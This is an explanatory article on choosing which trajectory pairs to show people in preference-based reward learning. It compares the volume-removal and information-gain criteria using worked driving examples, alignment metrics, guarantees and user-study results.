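# Choosing Which Comparisons to Show People When Learning Reward Functions, and Keeping Those Comparisons Realistic

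## What is a preference query, and why does it matter which ones are asked?

Preference-based reward learning is a way to learn how a person wants a machine to behave. In a preference query, the machine shows the person two behaviours, such as two short clips of a simulated car approaching an intersection, and the person says which is better. A learning algorithm uses the answers to infer a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour, and the machine then picks the behaviour that scores highest. Much of the research comes from robotics, but developers of language models also use this kind of answer, with people comparing two texts instead of two clips.

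Each answer is easy to give but carries little information, so it matters a lot which pairs the person sees. Researchers have designed selection rules in which the learner scores every candidate pair and asks about the one with the highest score. These rules reduce the number of questions needed, but they often pick pairs that look strange or that people find hard to judge.

### Why ask for comparisons at all

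Writing the reward function by hand has mostly gone badly in driving research. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of reward). They judged that 13 of them rewarded some rule of thumb about how to drive, when the reward should have measured the outcome of the drive. One reward function penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

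Another option is to have the person demonstrate the task, but this can fail whether or not the person is able to perform it. A robot arm with many joints, for example, may be too hard to control. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, studied a task people can perform. They had 15 people drive in a simulator and later ride as passengers in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles, one of which was secretly the passenger's own. The participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. Most chose the style they believed was theirs, but on each task between 46 and 67 per cent of them failed to recognise their own driving. The sample was small and consisted of students, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a car that copied these people's driving would have given many of them a ride they did not want.

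Numerical scores are a third possibility, but people struggle with those too. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) ask people only which of two trajectories is better, partly because it is hard to put a number on a trajectory. Similarly, for language models, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

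### The standard model, with a car

Suppose a car is coming up behind a slower vehicle. A trajectory, written ξ, is a finite sequence of states and actions: where the car is and how fast it moves at each moment, and what the steering and pedals do. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, describe each trajectory by a short list of measured properties, its features Φ(ξ). Their driving simulator has four: distance to the closest lane, speed, heading, and distance to the other vehicle. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

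R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

The learner has to find the weights w, which determine how much each feature counts. The designer picks the features beforehand, so if a person cares about something that no feature measures, no choice of weights can express it.

This simplified example uses only two features, speed and distance to the other vehicle, on an arbitrary scale. In trajectory A, the car keeps its speed and passes close by, so Φ(A) = (8, 2). In trajectory B, it slows down and stays farther away, so Φ(B) = (5, 6).

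People are not perfectly consistent, so the model gives a probability for each answer:

P(person picks A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and its curve is logistic. If the two rewards are equal, the person picks at random. As the gap widens, the probability of picking the better trajectory approaches 1. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) multiply the rewards by a coefficient β that represents the person's reliability. The person answers at random when β = 0 and never errs when β = ∞.

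The formula depends only on the difference in reward. Adding ten points to every trajectory's reward therefore wouldn't change any answers and couldn't be detected from any number of comparisons, as Liu and colleagues point out. The scale of the reward is similarly ambiguous. If a person never errs, doubling all the weights leaves every choice the same, so Biyik and colleagues restrict w to vectors of length at most 1.

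Suppose the learner knows the person is one of two types. One is in a hurry, with weights (0.8, 0.2) on speed and distance. The other is cautious, with weights (0.3, 0.7). The learner starts with even odds and asks the person to choose between A and B, and the person picks B. To apply Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each type's old probability by the probability that someone of that type would pick B, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

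| Candidate | R(A) | R(B) | Probability of picking B | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried (0.8, 0.2) | 6.8 | 5.2 | 0.168 | 0.500 | 0.162 |
| Cautious (0.3, 0.7) | 3.8 | 5.7 | 0.870 | 0.500 | 0.838 |

The products are 0.084 and 0.435, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column. That column is the posterior, the learner's probability distribution over reward functions after the answers so far. It becomes the starting belief for the next question.

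In practice the weights can take any value within a continuous range, so the posterior can't be written out as a table. Biyik and colleagues represent it with 1,000 sample weight vectors drawn with a Metropolis algorithm. This is a random walk through the space of weights that always accepts a step to a more probable point and sometimes accepts a step to a less probable one, so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its probability. Averages over the samples approximate integrals over the posterior. To estimate how likely the person is to pick A, the learner computes the logistic formula for each of the 1,000 vectors and takes the mean. Its best guess at w is the mean of the vectors.

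### What one answer is worth

A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. The learner above began with one bit of uncertainty and ended with 0.64, so the answer supplied 0.36 of a bit. A person who never errs would have supplied the whole bit, because picking B would have ruled out the hurried candidate. A pairwise question has only two possible answers, so it can't supply more than one bit on average. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for this kind of learning, gives the example of a car that speeds up at an intersection and one that slows down, where the comparison yields at most one bit however much information the clips contain.

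A question can also give the learner almost no information. Suppose the learner next shows a pair in which one trajectory is both faster (by 3) and farther from the other vehicle (by 4). The hurried person would pick it with probability 0.961 and the cautious person with probability 0.976. When the person picks it, the learner's belief in the cautious candidate rises only from 83.8 to 84.0 per cent, although the question took as much of the person's time as the first one.

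Random selection produces many such questions. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, proved how wasteful it can be in a related problem. A person ranks n objects by their closeness to a hidden ideal point, and the learner knows where the objects lie in a space of d dimensions. With 100 objects on a flat plane, about 12 million rankings are possible. Each answer can at best halve the number that remain, so any method needs at least 24 answers in the worst case, while there are 4,950 pairs to ask about. Their algorithm goes through the pairs in sequence and skips any whose answer already follows from earlier ones. On average, it needs a number of questions proportional to d log n. A learner that picks its pairs at random in advance must ask about nearly every possible pair.

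That result concerns recovering an entire ranking exactly, from answers that never contradict each other. A robot usually needs only roughly correct weights, and for that purpose random questions are still worse, but by less. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık et al., 2021) simulated people answering 20 questions about driving, with "about equal" as a permitted answer. With random questions, the learned weights reached a similarity of 0.64 to the true ones, where 1 is perfect. With questions chosen by information gain, a rule that favours questions whose answers are likely to reveal most about the reward function, they reached 0.77. In a second study, 18 people taught a robot to serve drinks, answering with a slider that also recorded how strongly they preferred one option. Reward functions learned from ten information-gain questions predicted people's later answers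 clearly better than those learned from ten random ones (p < .001). People also rated the resulting behaviour higher, though the difference was borderline (p ≈ .05).

### Where the pairs come from

A selection rule needs candidates to score. In pool-based selection, the learner picks the highest-scoring pair from a fixed set of existing trajectories. In query synthesis, the learner constructs a new pair of trajectories, adjusting the starting state and both action sequences to maximize the rule's score.

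Sadigh and colleagues synthesised their queries using a rule called volume removal, which selects queries whose answers should eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible. In simulated driving, their learner converged faster than alternatives that did not synthesise queries. But synthesis can be slow. Biyik and colleagues took an average of 36 seconds to synthesise one driving query, against about 3 seconds per query when they chose from a pool of 500,000 pairs. Part of that gap arose because they chose pool queries ten at a time, which spread the computation across the batch. Synthesis also did poorly in two of their other simulated tasks because the optimiser failed to find good queries, and it could not produce queries in a reasonable time for a mobile robot with an arm. Neither approach has replaced the other. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026)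 describes one method of each kind for teaching a controller that plans ahead, and both could outperform random sampling in numerical tests.

A query is feasible if its trajectories obey the system's dynamics, for example if a car could physically move that way. It is realistic if its trajectories resemble behaviour that could plausibly occur in use. Reversing down a motorway is feasible but unrealistic. Synthesis methods normally enforce feasibility as a constraint on the optimiser, but this constraint does not make queries realistic.

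A pool can also be unrealistic, depending on how its trajectories were generated. Biyik and colleagues had simulated machines take random actions. They argue that this does no harm because a learner can recover the true reward from comparisons between poor trajectories, as long as the pool covers the range of feature values. Basu, Singhal and Dragan instead built a pool of 7,000 driving queries in which every trajectory was optimal under some reward function. They first excluded implausible reward functions, such as those that gave the car an incentive to crash. A selection rule using such a pool can show people only trajectories that met the designers' criteria.

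### How researchers measure success

The commonest yardstick in this literature is probably the alignment metric, the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones:

alignment = (ŵ · w) / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w‖)

It equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. If the person in the worked example is the cautious one, the learner's average weights start at an alignment of 0.89 and reach 0.99 after one answer, B. At 0.99, the learner still assigns the hurried candidate a 16 per cent probability.

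High alignment between estimated and true reward weights does not guarantee good behaviour. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) give a small navigation example in which a user weights two features equally, (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an alignment of 0.98, but the path planned from one collected 98 per cent of the achievable reward and the path from the other 92 per cent. When the goal moved, the ranking of the two estimates reversed. They also proved that the loss of reward can be arbitrarily large at any alignment below 1. Across random driving problems, the correlation between alignment and reward collected averaged only 0.45.

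Many researchers measure the behaviour directly instead. They plan a trajectory with the learned weights and calculate its reward under the true weights, as a fraction of the best achievable reward. This relative reward is closer to what people care about, but it measures behaviour in only one situation at a time. In the same driving simulator, relative reward in one scenario correlated at only 0.48 with relative reward in another.

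Both of these measures need the true weights, which nobody has for a real person. Studies with people therefore often hold back some answers and check how well the learned model predicts them. Wilde and colleagues warn that noisy answers distort this score, because a model that expects erratic answers is penalised only slightly for a wrong prediction. A deeper problem arises once a machine optimises the learned reward, since it may then behave in ways unlike anything in the test data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low test error guarantees good behaviour, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic data distributions under which the optimised behaviour can still be poor. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025),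 is another measure that needs no true reward. It compares a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking that the reward function implies.

Because knowing the true weights is so convenient, many experiments use no people, or bring them in only at the end. The researcher draws a random weight vector, treats it as the truth, and has a program answer the queries accordingly. Biyik and colleagues tested their methods on 100 such simulated users per task, all of whom answered without error, before recruiting ten real ones. Other researchers add noise from the logistic model. Either way, the program applies the same formula to a sensible overtaking manoeuvre and to a car spinning on the spot, and its chance of error depends only on the gap in reward. If real people find the spinning car harder to judge, this kind of simulation will not show it.

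## How does volume removal choose a query, and where does it fail?

Volume removal became popular for trajectory queries after Sadigh and colleagues used it in 2017. Researchers had already been choosing comparisons actively. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) cites Guo and Sanner's 2010 method for eliciting preferences with pairwise questions, and a 2012 algorithm by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag that brought active preference learning to reinforcement learning. The 2017 work differed by showing people continuous trajectories of a system moving among other cars or people, which the learner constructed from scratch. Sadigh and colleagues had the learner choose the situations as well as the trajectories because the learned reward function depends strongly on which ones are used in training.

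### What "volume" means

The remaining volume is the sum of the products in Bayes' rule before the learner rescales them to add up to 1. In the example of the hurried and cautious drivers, the person picked B, and the two products were 0.084 and 0.435. Their sum is 0.519, so the answer removed 0.481 of the original volume of 1. If the person had picked A, the products would have been 0.416 and 0.065, and the answer would have removed 0.519.

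The learner has to choose the query before it knows the answer, so it scores each query by the smaller of the two amounts, here 0.481. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write the rule this way, with slightly different symbols:

maximise, over x⁰, u_other, u_A and u_B, the value of min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

E is the average over the learner's current distribution of weights w. The four quantities above it, which define the query, are the starting state, the actions of the other vehicles, and the two action sequences that produce trajectories A and B.

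Each query draws a flat boundary through the space of weights, with the weight vectors that favour A on one side and those that favour B on the other. If the person never errs, their answer rules out every weight vector on one side. The rule scores a query by the smaller side's probability, so it favours boundaries that cut the remaining probability in half, much as a good player of twenty questions tries to halve the possibilities. When people make errors, weight vectors that favour the option the person rejected become less probable but aren't ruled out.

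### Building the two trajectories

The learner chooses actions, and a model of the dynamics calculates each state from the previous state and those actions, so every trajectory obeys the simulated physics. The search can still be large. In the driving task that Bıyık and colleagues used, the car receives a steering value and an acceleration value five times, each pair lasting ten time steps. That makes ten numbers per trajectory and twenty per query, not counting any changes to the starting state or the other car.

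Before each search, the learner draws new sample weight vectors from its current distribution. Sadigh and colleagues used a log-concave distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the probability curves downwards everywhere. Such a distribution can't have more than one peak, which makes it easier for a random walk to sample from it accurately.

The search is harder because the score has many peaks as a function of the actions. The features contribute to this. One driving feature, for instance, is the average of exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre, so it rises and falls as the car crosses lanes. A quasi-Newton optimiser, which uses slopes to estimate how the score curves, climbs from its starting point to a nearby peak and stops there, even if a higher one exists elsewhere. Some later methods avoid this kind of search. The synthesis method in *Active Learning MPC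 Objective Functions from Preferences*, for example, generates new pairs with the controller it has learned so far.

### What the guarantee covers

Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. The learner instead chooses greedily, picking the best single question each time without planning ahead. Sadigh and colleagues proved that if the best adaptive strategy removes a certain volume with N questions, the greedy learner removes at least 1 − ε times that volume after N × ln(1/ε) questions. If ε is 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so a greedy learner with 30 questions removes at least 95 per cent of what the best strategy removes with ten.

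The proof depends on diminishing returns. A question asked after other answers have shrunk the volume is expected to remove no more than it would have removed earlier. When Bıyık and Sadigh extended the result to queries chosen in batches, they assumed that people answer exactly as the response model predicts, and they ignored errors from sampling the weights and from the optimiser. Ignoring optimiser error is a strong assumption when the optimiser finds only a local optimum. The bound also covers only the volume removed, and a learner can remove volume without learning anything about the person.

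### The driving experiments

In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues also found a speed advantage over approaches that did not choose queries actively. They then ran a user study, in which the learned reward functions were similar across participants. People may broadly agree about how a car should drive, or the features may have been too coarse to capture their differences.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) supports the case for synthesis in a different setting: tuning a controller that keeps a unicycle robot, a simple machine that drives forward and turns, on a given path. Constructing queries in the continuous space of controller settings performed best in every experiment. Choosing from a sampled set of candidates consistently outperformed random synthesis and sometimes did about as well as continuous synthesis. However, the learner maximised information gain,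 so the results support searching a continuous space but provide little evidence about volume removal.

### Why two identical trajectories get the highest score

Bıyık and colleagues showed a basic flaw in volume removal, which gives the highest possible score to a query that shows the same trajectory twice. The flaw affects both the version they used, which scores a query by the expected volume removed, and the 2017 version, which uses the smaller of the volumes that the two possible answers would remove.

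Let p be the learner's average predicted probability that the person picks the first option.

1. If the person picks the first option, the remaining volume is p, so the answer removes 1 − p. If the person picks the second, the answer removes p.
2. The first answer has probability p and the second has probability 1 − p. The expected volume removed is therefore p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, which equals 1 − p² − (1 − p)².
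3. This expression can be rewritten as ½ − 2(p − ½)². The squared term is never negative, so the score can't exceed ½, and it reaches ½ only when p = ½.
4. If both options are the same trajectory, they have the same reward whatever the person's weights are. The response model then gives a probability of ½ for every candidate. The average is also ½, so the score is as high as it can be.

The same argument works for a query with K options, where the maximum is 1 − 1/K. The 2017 version takes the smaller of p and 1 − p, which also peaks at p = ½. (One line of the published proof squares each candidate's probability before averaging. The formula the researchers give for use with samples squares the average, as above, and only that version fits their own examples.)

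The two-driver example shows how bad volume removal's choice of query can be. The table gives the scores of three queries when the learner starts by assigning equal probability to the hurried and cautious types.

| Query | Average probability of picking the first option | Score | Effect of an answer on the learner's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against A | 0.500 | 0.500 | None |
| A against B | 0.481 | 0.499 | One type rises from 50 to about 85 per cent |
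| A faster car that also keeps more distance, against a slower, closer one | 0.969 | 0.061 | Almost none |

The rule correctly gives a low score to the third query, because nearly everyone would answer it the same way. But it ranks the useless first query slightly above the useful second one. Ten identical-pair questions would remove 99.9 per cent of the original volume, since each answer halves what is left. But each answer would halve every candidate's share equally, so after rescaling, the learner's beliefs would be unchanged.

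Volume removal can choose poor queries because its score depends only on how well the learner can predict the answer. The score doesn't distinguish between answers that are unpredictable because the learner doesn't know what the person wants, in which case asking is useful, and answers that are unpredictable because the person has no reason to choose one option over the other.

### Why the method worked anyway

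Bıyık and colleagues attribute volume removal's good results in simulated driving to the optimiser's failure to find the global maximum, which is a useless query. The optimiser usually started from two different action sequences and stopped at a local maximum where the trajectories still differed, so the query could be informative. If this explanation is right, a better optimiser could have made the learner worse by finding the useless query.

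This is plausible, but judging by the formula, ties probably matter too. Every query with p = ½ has the maximum score, including very informative ones, so an optimiser that reaches the global maximum can still return a good query, partly by luck.

Ties are worst for the first question. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform distribution over all weight vectors of length at most 1. Each vector w then has an equally probable opposite, −w, and their probabilities of picking the first option add up to 1. The average is therefore exactly ½ for every pair of trajectories, so the rule cannot rank the questions. In practice the learner uses a finite sample of vectors, and small chance imbalances lower the scores of most pairs, while a pair of identical trajectories still scores exactly ½.

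The result also depends on the exact response model. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh approximate the logistic formula with min(1, exp(r)), where r is the reward of the chosen option minus the reward of the other. For two identical trajectories, r is 0 and the approximation gives 1 for both answers, so neither answer removes any volume. A program that also used this approximation in the 2017 score could therefore avoid the flaw, since it would give the identical pair 0, the lowest possible score, and A against B about 0.40.

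Letting people answer "about equal" helps a little. Bıyık and colleagues found that this third answer improved volume removal in simulation, partly because an identical pair no longer gets the highest possible score. With the setting they used, though, the pair would still score 0.64 out of a possible 0.67, so the rule penalises it only slightly.

### Different trajectories can be just as hard to compare

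Forbidding identical pairs wouldn't solve the problem, because two different options can still be too similar for people to tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table and needs to learn how fast to move. The possible speeds run from 0 to 10 metres per second, and the robot initially treats them all as equally likely. A query that splits this range in half might ask whether the person would prefer the robot to reach for the plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. An error-free answer would eliminate half the candidates, but almost nobody could see the difference between the two speeds.

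Suppose a person's reward falls by one point for every metre per second between the robot's speed and their ideal. Someone whose ideal is 3 would give a speed of 4.9 a reward of −1.9 and a speed of 5.1 a reward of −2.1. The logistic model predicts that this person picks the slower option only 55 per cent of the time. If the robot offers 2 or 8 metres per second instead, the boundary is still at 5, because people prefer whichever speed is closer to their ideal. But the rewards are now −1 and −5, and the model predicts that the same person picks the better option 98 per cent of the time.

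Both queries have an average probability of ½ across the whole range of ideal speeds, so volume removal gives them the same score. Any pair whose rewards are nearly equal under all plausible weights will also score close to the maximum. A rule based only on the average therefore cannot filter out questions like the first. In a user study by Bıyık and colleagues, participants said they could not tell the options apart in several of the volume-removal queries.

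The damage from such a question depends on what the learner assumes about errors. If it correctly expects the person to be right 55 per cent of the time, it will hardly change its beliefs after either answer, and the main loss is the person's time. If it overestimates people's reliability, it will treat a near-random answer as good evidence. If it assumes that people never err, one wrong answer about 4.9 and 5.1 would eliminate the half of the range that contains the person's true ideal, and no later answer could restore it.

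## How does the information-gain criterion choose a comparison?

Information gain scores a question by how much the learner expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the person's weights. Bıyık and colleagues proposed it for trajectory queries in a 2019 paper, which also showed that volume removal gives its highest score to pairs of identical trajectories. Information gain gives these pairs zero, the lowest possible score, because neither answer would change the learner's beliefs.

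### Deriving the criterion

The criterion measures uncertainty by entropy, written H. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the result is in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, a 95-to-5 split has 0.29, and a certainty has 0. Information gain is the entropy of the learner's current belief minus the entropy it expects to have left after the answer:

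I(w; answer) = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

In the example of the person who is equally likely to be hurried or cautious, the choice is between keeping speed (trajectory A) and slowing down (trajectory B). The learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which type the person is. It would have 0.64 bits left if the person picked B, which has probability 0.519, and 0.57 bits left if the person picked A. The probability-weighted average is 0.61 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.39 bits.

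This form is awkward to use, because the learner would have to work out a new posterior, and its entropy, for each possible answer to every candidate question. Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. It can take the form P(w | answer) / P(w) = P(answer | w) / P(answer). The information gain is the average logarithm of the left-hand side, so it must also be the average logarithm of the right-hand side, which works out as

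I(w; answer) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

Each entropy now concerns only the two possible answers. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering, which would remain even if the learner knew the weights exactly, averaged over the weights the learner considers possible. In the driving example, the learner gives A a 48.1 per cent chance, so its uncertainty is just under 1 bit. A hurried person would pick A with probability 0.832, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty, and a cautious person with probability 0.130, which leaves 0.56. The average of these is 0.61 bits, and subtracting it from the first term again gives 0.39.

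Unlike volume removal, information gain subtracts the unpredictability that comes from the person having no clear preference, so the designer doesn't need a separate penalty for hard questions. In the earlier example of the robot that picks up plates, the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second gains about 0.007 bits, while the choice between 2 and 8 metres per second gains about 0.76 bits.

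These scores depend on how accurately the response model describes people's answers. In the logistic model, a question is hard only when the gap in reward is small. If a designer assumes that people never err, the second term is zero for every pair with unequal rewards, and information gain and volume removal both favour the most even split. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, point out the same equivalence for error-free tests in general. The advantage of information gain over volume removal therefore comes entirely from modelling people's errors.

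### Three queries compared

Suppose two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, are equally likely, and the learner can choose among three queries. The table gives the probability that a person with each weight vector picks the first option. All entropies are in bits.

| Query | Under w₁ | Under w₂ | Learner's uncertainty | Person's own uncertainty | Information gain | Volume removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
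| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.349 |

Volume removal scores Query 1 and Query 2 the same, because the average probability is ½ in both. But an answer to Query 1 gives the learner no information, while either answer to Query 2 moves its belief from 50 to 95 per cent.

Query 3 lies in between. Both kinds of person lean towards the first option, and if the person picks it, the learner's belief in w₁ rises only to 61 per cent. Picking the second option would raise its belief in w₂ to 89 per cent, but the chance of that is less than one in four. Volume removal ranks this query below the useless Query 1.

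### Computing the score

With continuous weights, the learner replaces the averages with sums over M weight vectors sampled from its current belief. Bıyık and colleagues derive this estimate:

score = (1/M) Σ_answer Σ_w P(answer | w) · log₂ [ M · P(answer | w) / Σ_w′ P(answer | w′) ]

The fraction is the probability of an answer under one weight vector divided by its average probability under all of them. In Query 2, the first option has probability 0.95 under w₁ and an average probability of 0.5, so it contributes 0.95 × log₂ 1.9 = 0.88 to the sum. Under w₂ its probability is 0.05, so it contributes 0.05 × log₂ 0.1 = −0.17. The second option contributes the same two numbers with the weight vectors swapped. The four terms add up to 1.43, and dividing by M = 2 gives 0.71, as in the table.

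Volume removal uses the same answer probabilities as information gain, so the two rules take about the same amount of computation. With 100 samples and a pool of 500,000 pairs, either rule requires 50 million evaluations of the logistic formula per question.

The idea is much older than its use with robots. In Bayesian experimental design, a scientist starts with a probability for each hypothesis and for each test's possible outcomes under that hypothesis. The scientist then looks for the tests that will identify the right hypothesis using the fewest resources. Golovin and colleagues give the examples of choosing experiments to compare theories and choosing medical procedures to diagnose a patient. In a preference query, the hypotheses are weight vectors, the test is a pair of trajectories, and the outcome is the person's choice. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 1992 paper by David MacKay on selecting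 data by its information content and a 2011 paper by Neil Houlsby and others that covered preference learning.

The two-entropy form doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) uses it to choose which vibrations people compare. The reward model is a Gaussian process, a flexible model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for every possible vibration. Participants also report how confident they are in each answer. The learner can't know this confidence before asking, so it assumes a fixed noise level when scoring candidate pairs.

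### What a greedy learner can guarantee

Like volume removal, information gain picks the best next question without planning further ahead. The 2019 paper included a theorem guaranteeing that this would not be much worse than planning ahead. The theorem assumed that the learner chooses from a finite set of questions, that sampling causes no errors, and that people answer as the response model predicts. Its bound was the same as the one for volume removal, with information in place of volume.

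The proof relied on submodularity, or diminishing returns. Adding a question to a list gains no more, on average, than adding it to a shorter part of that list. Information gain has this property as long as each answer depends only on the question and the person's weights. The guarantee therefore holds for a learner that fixes its whole list of questions in advance. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses the same mathematics to select observations, such as readings from a network of sensors. In that setting, choosing a fixed number of observations greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the value of the best set of that size.

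A preference learner, however, chooses each question after hearing the earlier answers. The corresponding guarantee needs a stronger condition, which *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) introduced. Under this condition, another answer never raises the expected benefit of a later question, whatever the answers so far. Information gain doesn't meet this condition, because a surprising answer can leave the learner more uncertain.

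Suppose the learner is 95 per cent sure of w₁. Asking Query 2 is worth 0.17 bits, since the learner expects the person to pick the first option. If the person picks the second, the learner's belief in w₁ falls to 50 per cent, and a similar follow-up question is worth 0.71 bits. Averaged over both answers, the follow-up is worth 0.08 bits, so returns diminish on average. But they rise sharply after the surprising answer, and the adaptive proof requires that this never happen.

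For this reason, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) dropped the guarantee. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) doesn't offer one either. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), which covers learning from people with several different reward functions, adds that greedy information gain is not guaranteed to come within any constant factor of the optimum.

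Golovin and colleagues study a related problem, where n hypotheses fall into groups and the learner only has to identify the right group. They show that greedily maximising information about the group can take on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best strategy, because some tests reveal little separately but a lot together.

If people never err and the list of candidate reward functions is finite, the greedy rule needs on average at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy, where p_min is the probability of the least likely candidate. With 1,000 equally likely candidates, that factor is about 8. When people do make errors, the evidence for information gain is experimental. Volume removal still has a guarantee in that case, but it covers only the volume removed.

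### When to stop asking

Information gain is measured in bits, so Bıyık and colleagues can subtract from it a cost c(Q) in the same unit. This cost could represent the time an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The learner picks the query with the highest value of I(w; answer) − c(Q) and stops when that highest value is negative. If c(Q) were 0.2 bits for every question, for example, the learner would ask Query 2 but not Query 3.

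The researchers present this as the optimal stopping rule. Their proof adds up the information gains from any list of future questions and uses diminishing returns to show that, on average, no question will provide more information later than it would now. So if even the best question isn't worth its cost now, no list of questions can be worth its total cost.

Like the greedy guarantee, that argument works for a fixed list of questions but does not cover a learner that adapts its questions to the answers. Suppose a person is equally likely to be hurried or cautious and, independently, equally likely to mind lane changes or not. One question separates hurried from cautious people with 97 per cent reliability and gains 0.81 bits. A second identifies, almost without error, the hurried people who mind lane changes, and a third does the same for the cautious people who mind them. Asked first,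 each of these also gains 0.81 bits. If a question costs 0.85 bits, the learner stops immediately under the rule. But asking the first question and then whichever of the other two suits the answer would gain 1.8 bits for a cost of 1.7. The rule can therefore make the learner stop too early, although it remains a sensible default.

In simulations of all four tasks, the rule stopped asking questions when the total information minus cost was close to its maximum. Bıyık and colleagues used a lower cost for pairs that differed mainly in one feature, because people may find such pairs easier to interpret. They set the overall level of the cost by finding where learning levelled off for 100 simulated users, then tested it on another 100. A constant cost gave similar results. Neither version was based on measurements of the burden a question places on real people, so a designer would still have to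 decide how many seconds of someone's time a bit of information is worth.

*Beyond Labels* (2026) avoids this exchange rate by dividing expected information by expected response time. People either rank a set of items or select one from it. Larger sets always gave more information per question, but for selection questions the information per unit of time peaked at three items. With a different model of response times, the best question was to select one of two items. The best type of question can therefore depend on how quickly people can use a particular interface.

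### The 2019 experiments

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in four simulated tasks. One was an abstract linear system with six state variables. The others were the driving simulator, a machine that tosses a capsule-shaped object into baskets, and a Fetch robot (a wheeled base with one arm) that reaches for an object among obstacles. For each task they simulated 100 users, each with a random weight vector, and used both rules to choose from the same pool of 500,000 random pairs.

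Information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal in every task, with or without an "about equal" option. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially early on. Random selection led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain, so much of the difference came from volume removal picking unusually hard questions. Information gain also learned faster in the three tasks where the researchers synthesised queries instead of choosing them from a pool.

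These simulations favour information gain in one respect, because the simulated users made errors according to the same logistic formula that the learner used to predict them. The criterion's estimate of which questions were hard was therefore exactly right, but it would not be with real people.

The user studies are a better test. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 worked with a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked plain-language descriptions of the features, to encourage them to answer consistently. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

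| Measure | Result | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing, rated from 1 to 7 after each question | Information gain easier in all three tasks | p < 0.005 |
| Pairs that participants could not tell apart | Fewer with information gain in driving and tossing | p < 0.05 (driving), p < 0.005 (tossing) |
| Which final behaviour better matched the participant's preferences | Information gain preferred in driving and tossing | p < 0.05 in both |

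The last result matters most, because a question can be easy without being useful. The researchers optimised one trajectory for each learned reward function and showed participants both. They left out the Fetch robot because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long. The samples were small, and ranking the features beforehand may have made participants more consistent than ordinary users would be. The study is good evidence that information gain beats volume removal with real people, but without random questions for comparison, it can't show how much of the benefit comes from asking good questions and how much from avoiding volume removal's bad ones.

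The 2020 paper and Bıyık's 2022 thesis report this comparison again, with the same numbers of participants and the same significance levels. The three publications describe one set of experiments, so they shouldn't count as independent replications.

### Starting from a demonstration

The 2020 paper also covers DemPref, a method that combines comparisons with demonstrations, which Malayandi Palan and others had introduced in 2019. A demonstration, such as a person steering the robot arm by remote control, contains far more information than one comparison but is often clumsy. DemPref uses demonstrations to form the learner's initial belief:

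initial belief in w ∝ exp(β · w · ΣΦ(demonstration)) × prior belief in w

The sum runs over the demonstrations, and the coefficient β controls how much the learner trusts them. The researchers usually set β to a low value, 0.02. The learner then asks comparison questions to refine this belief.

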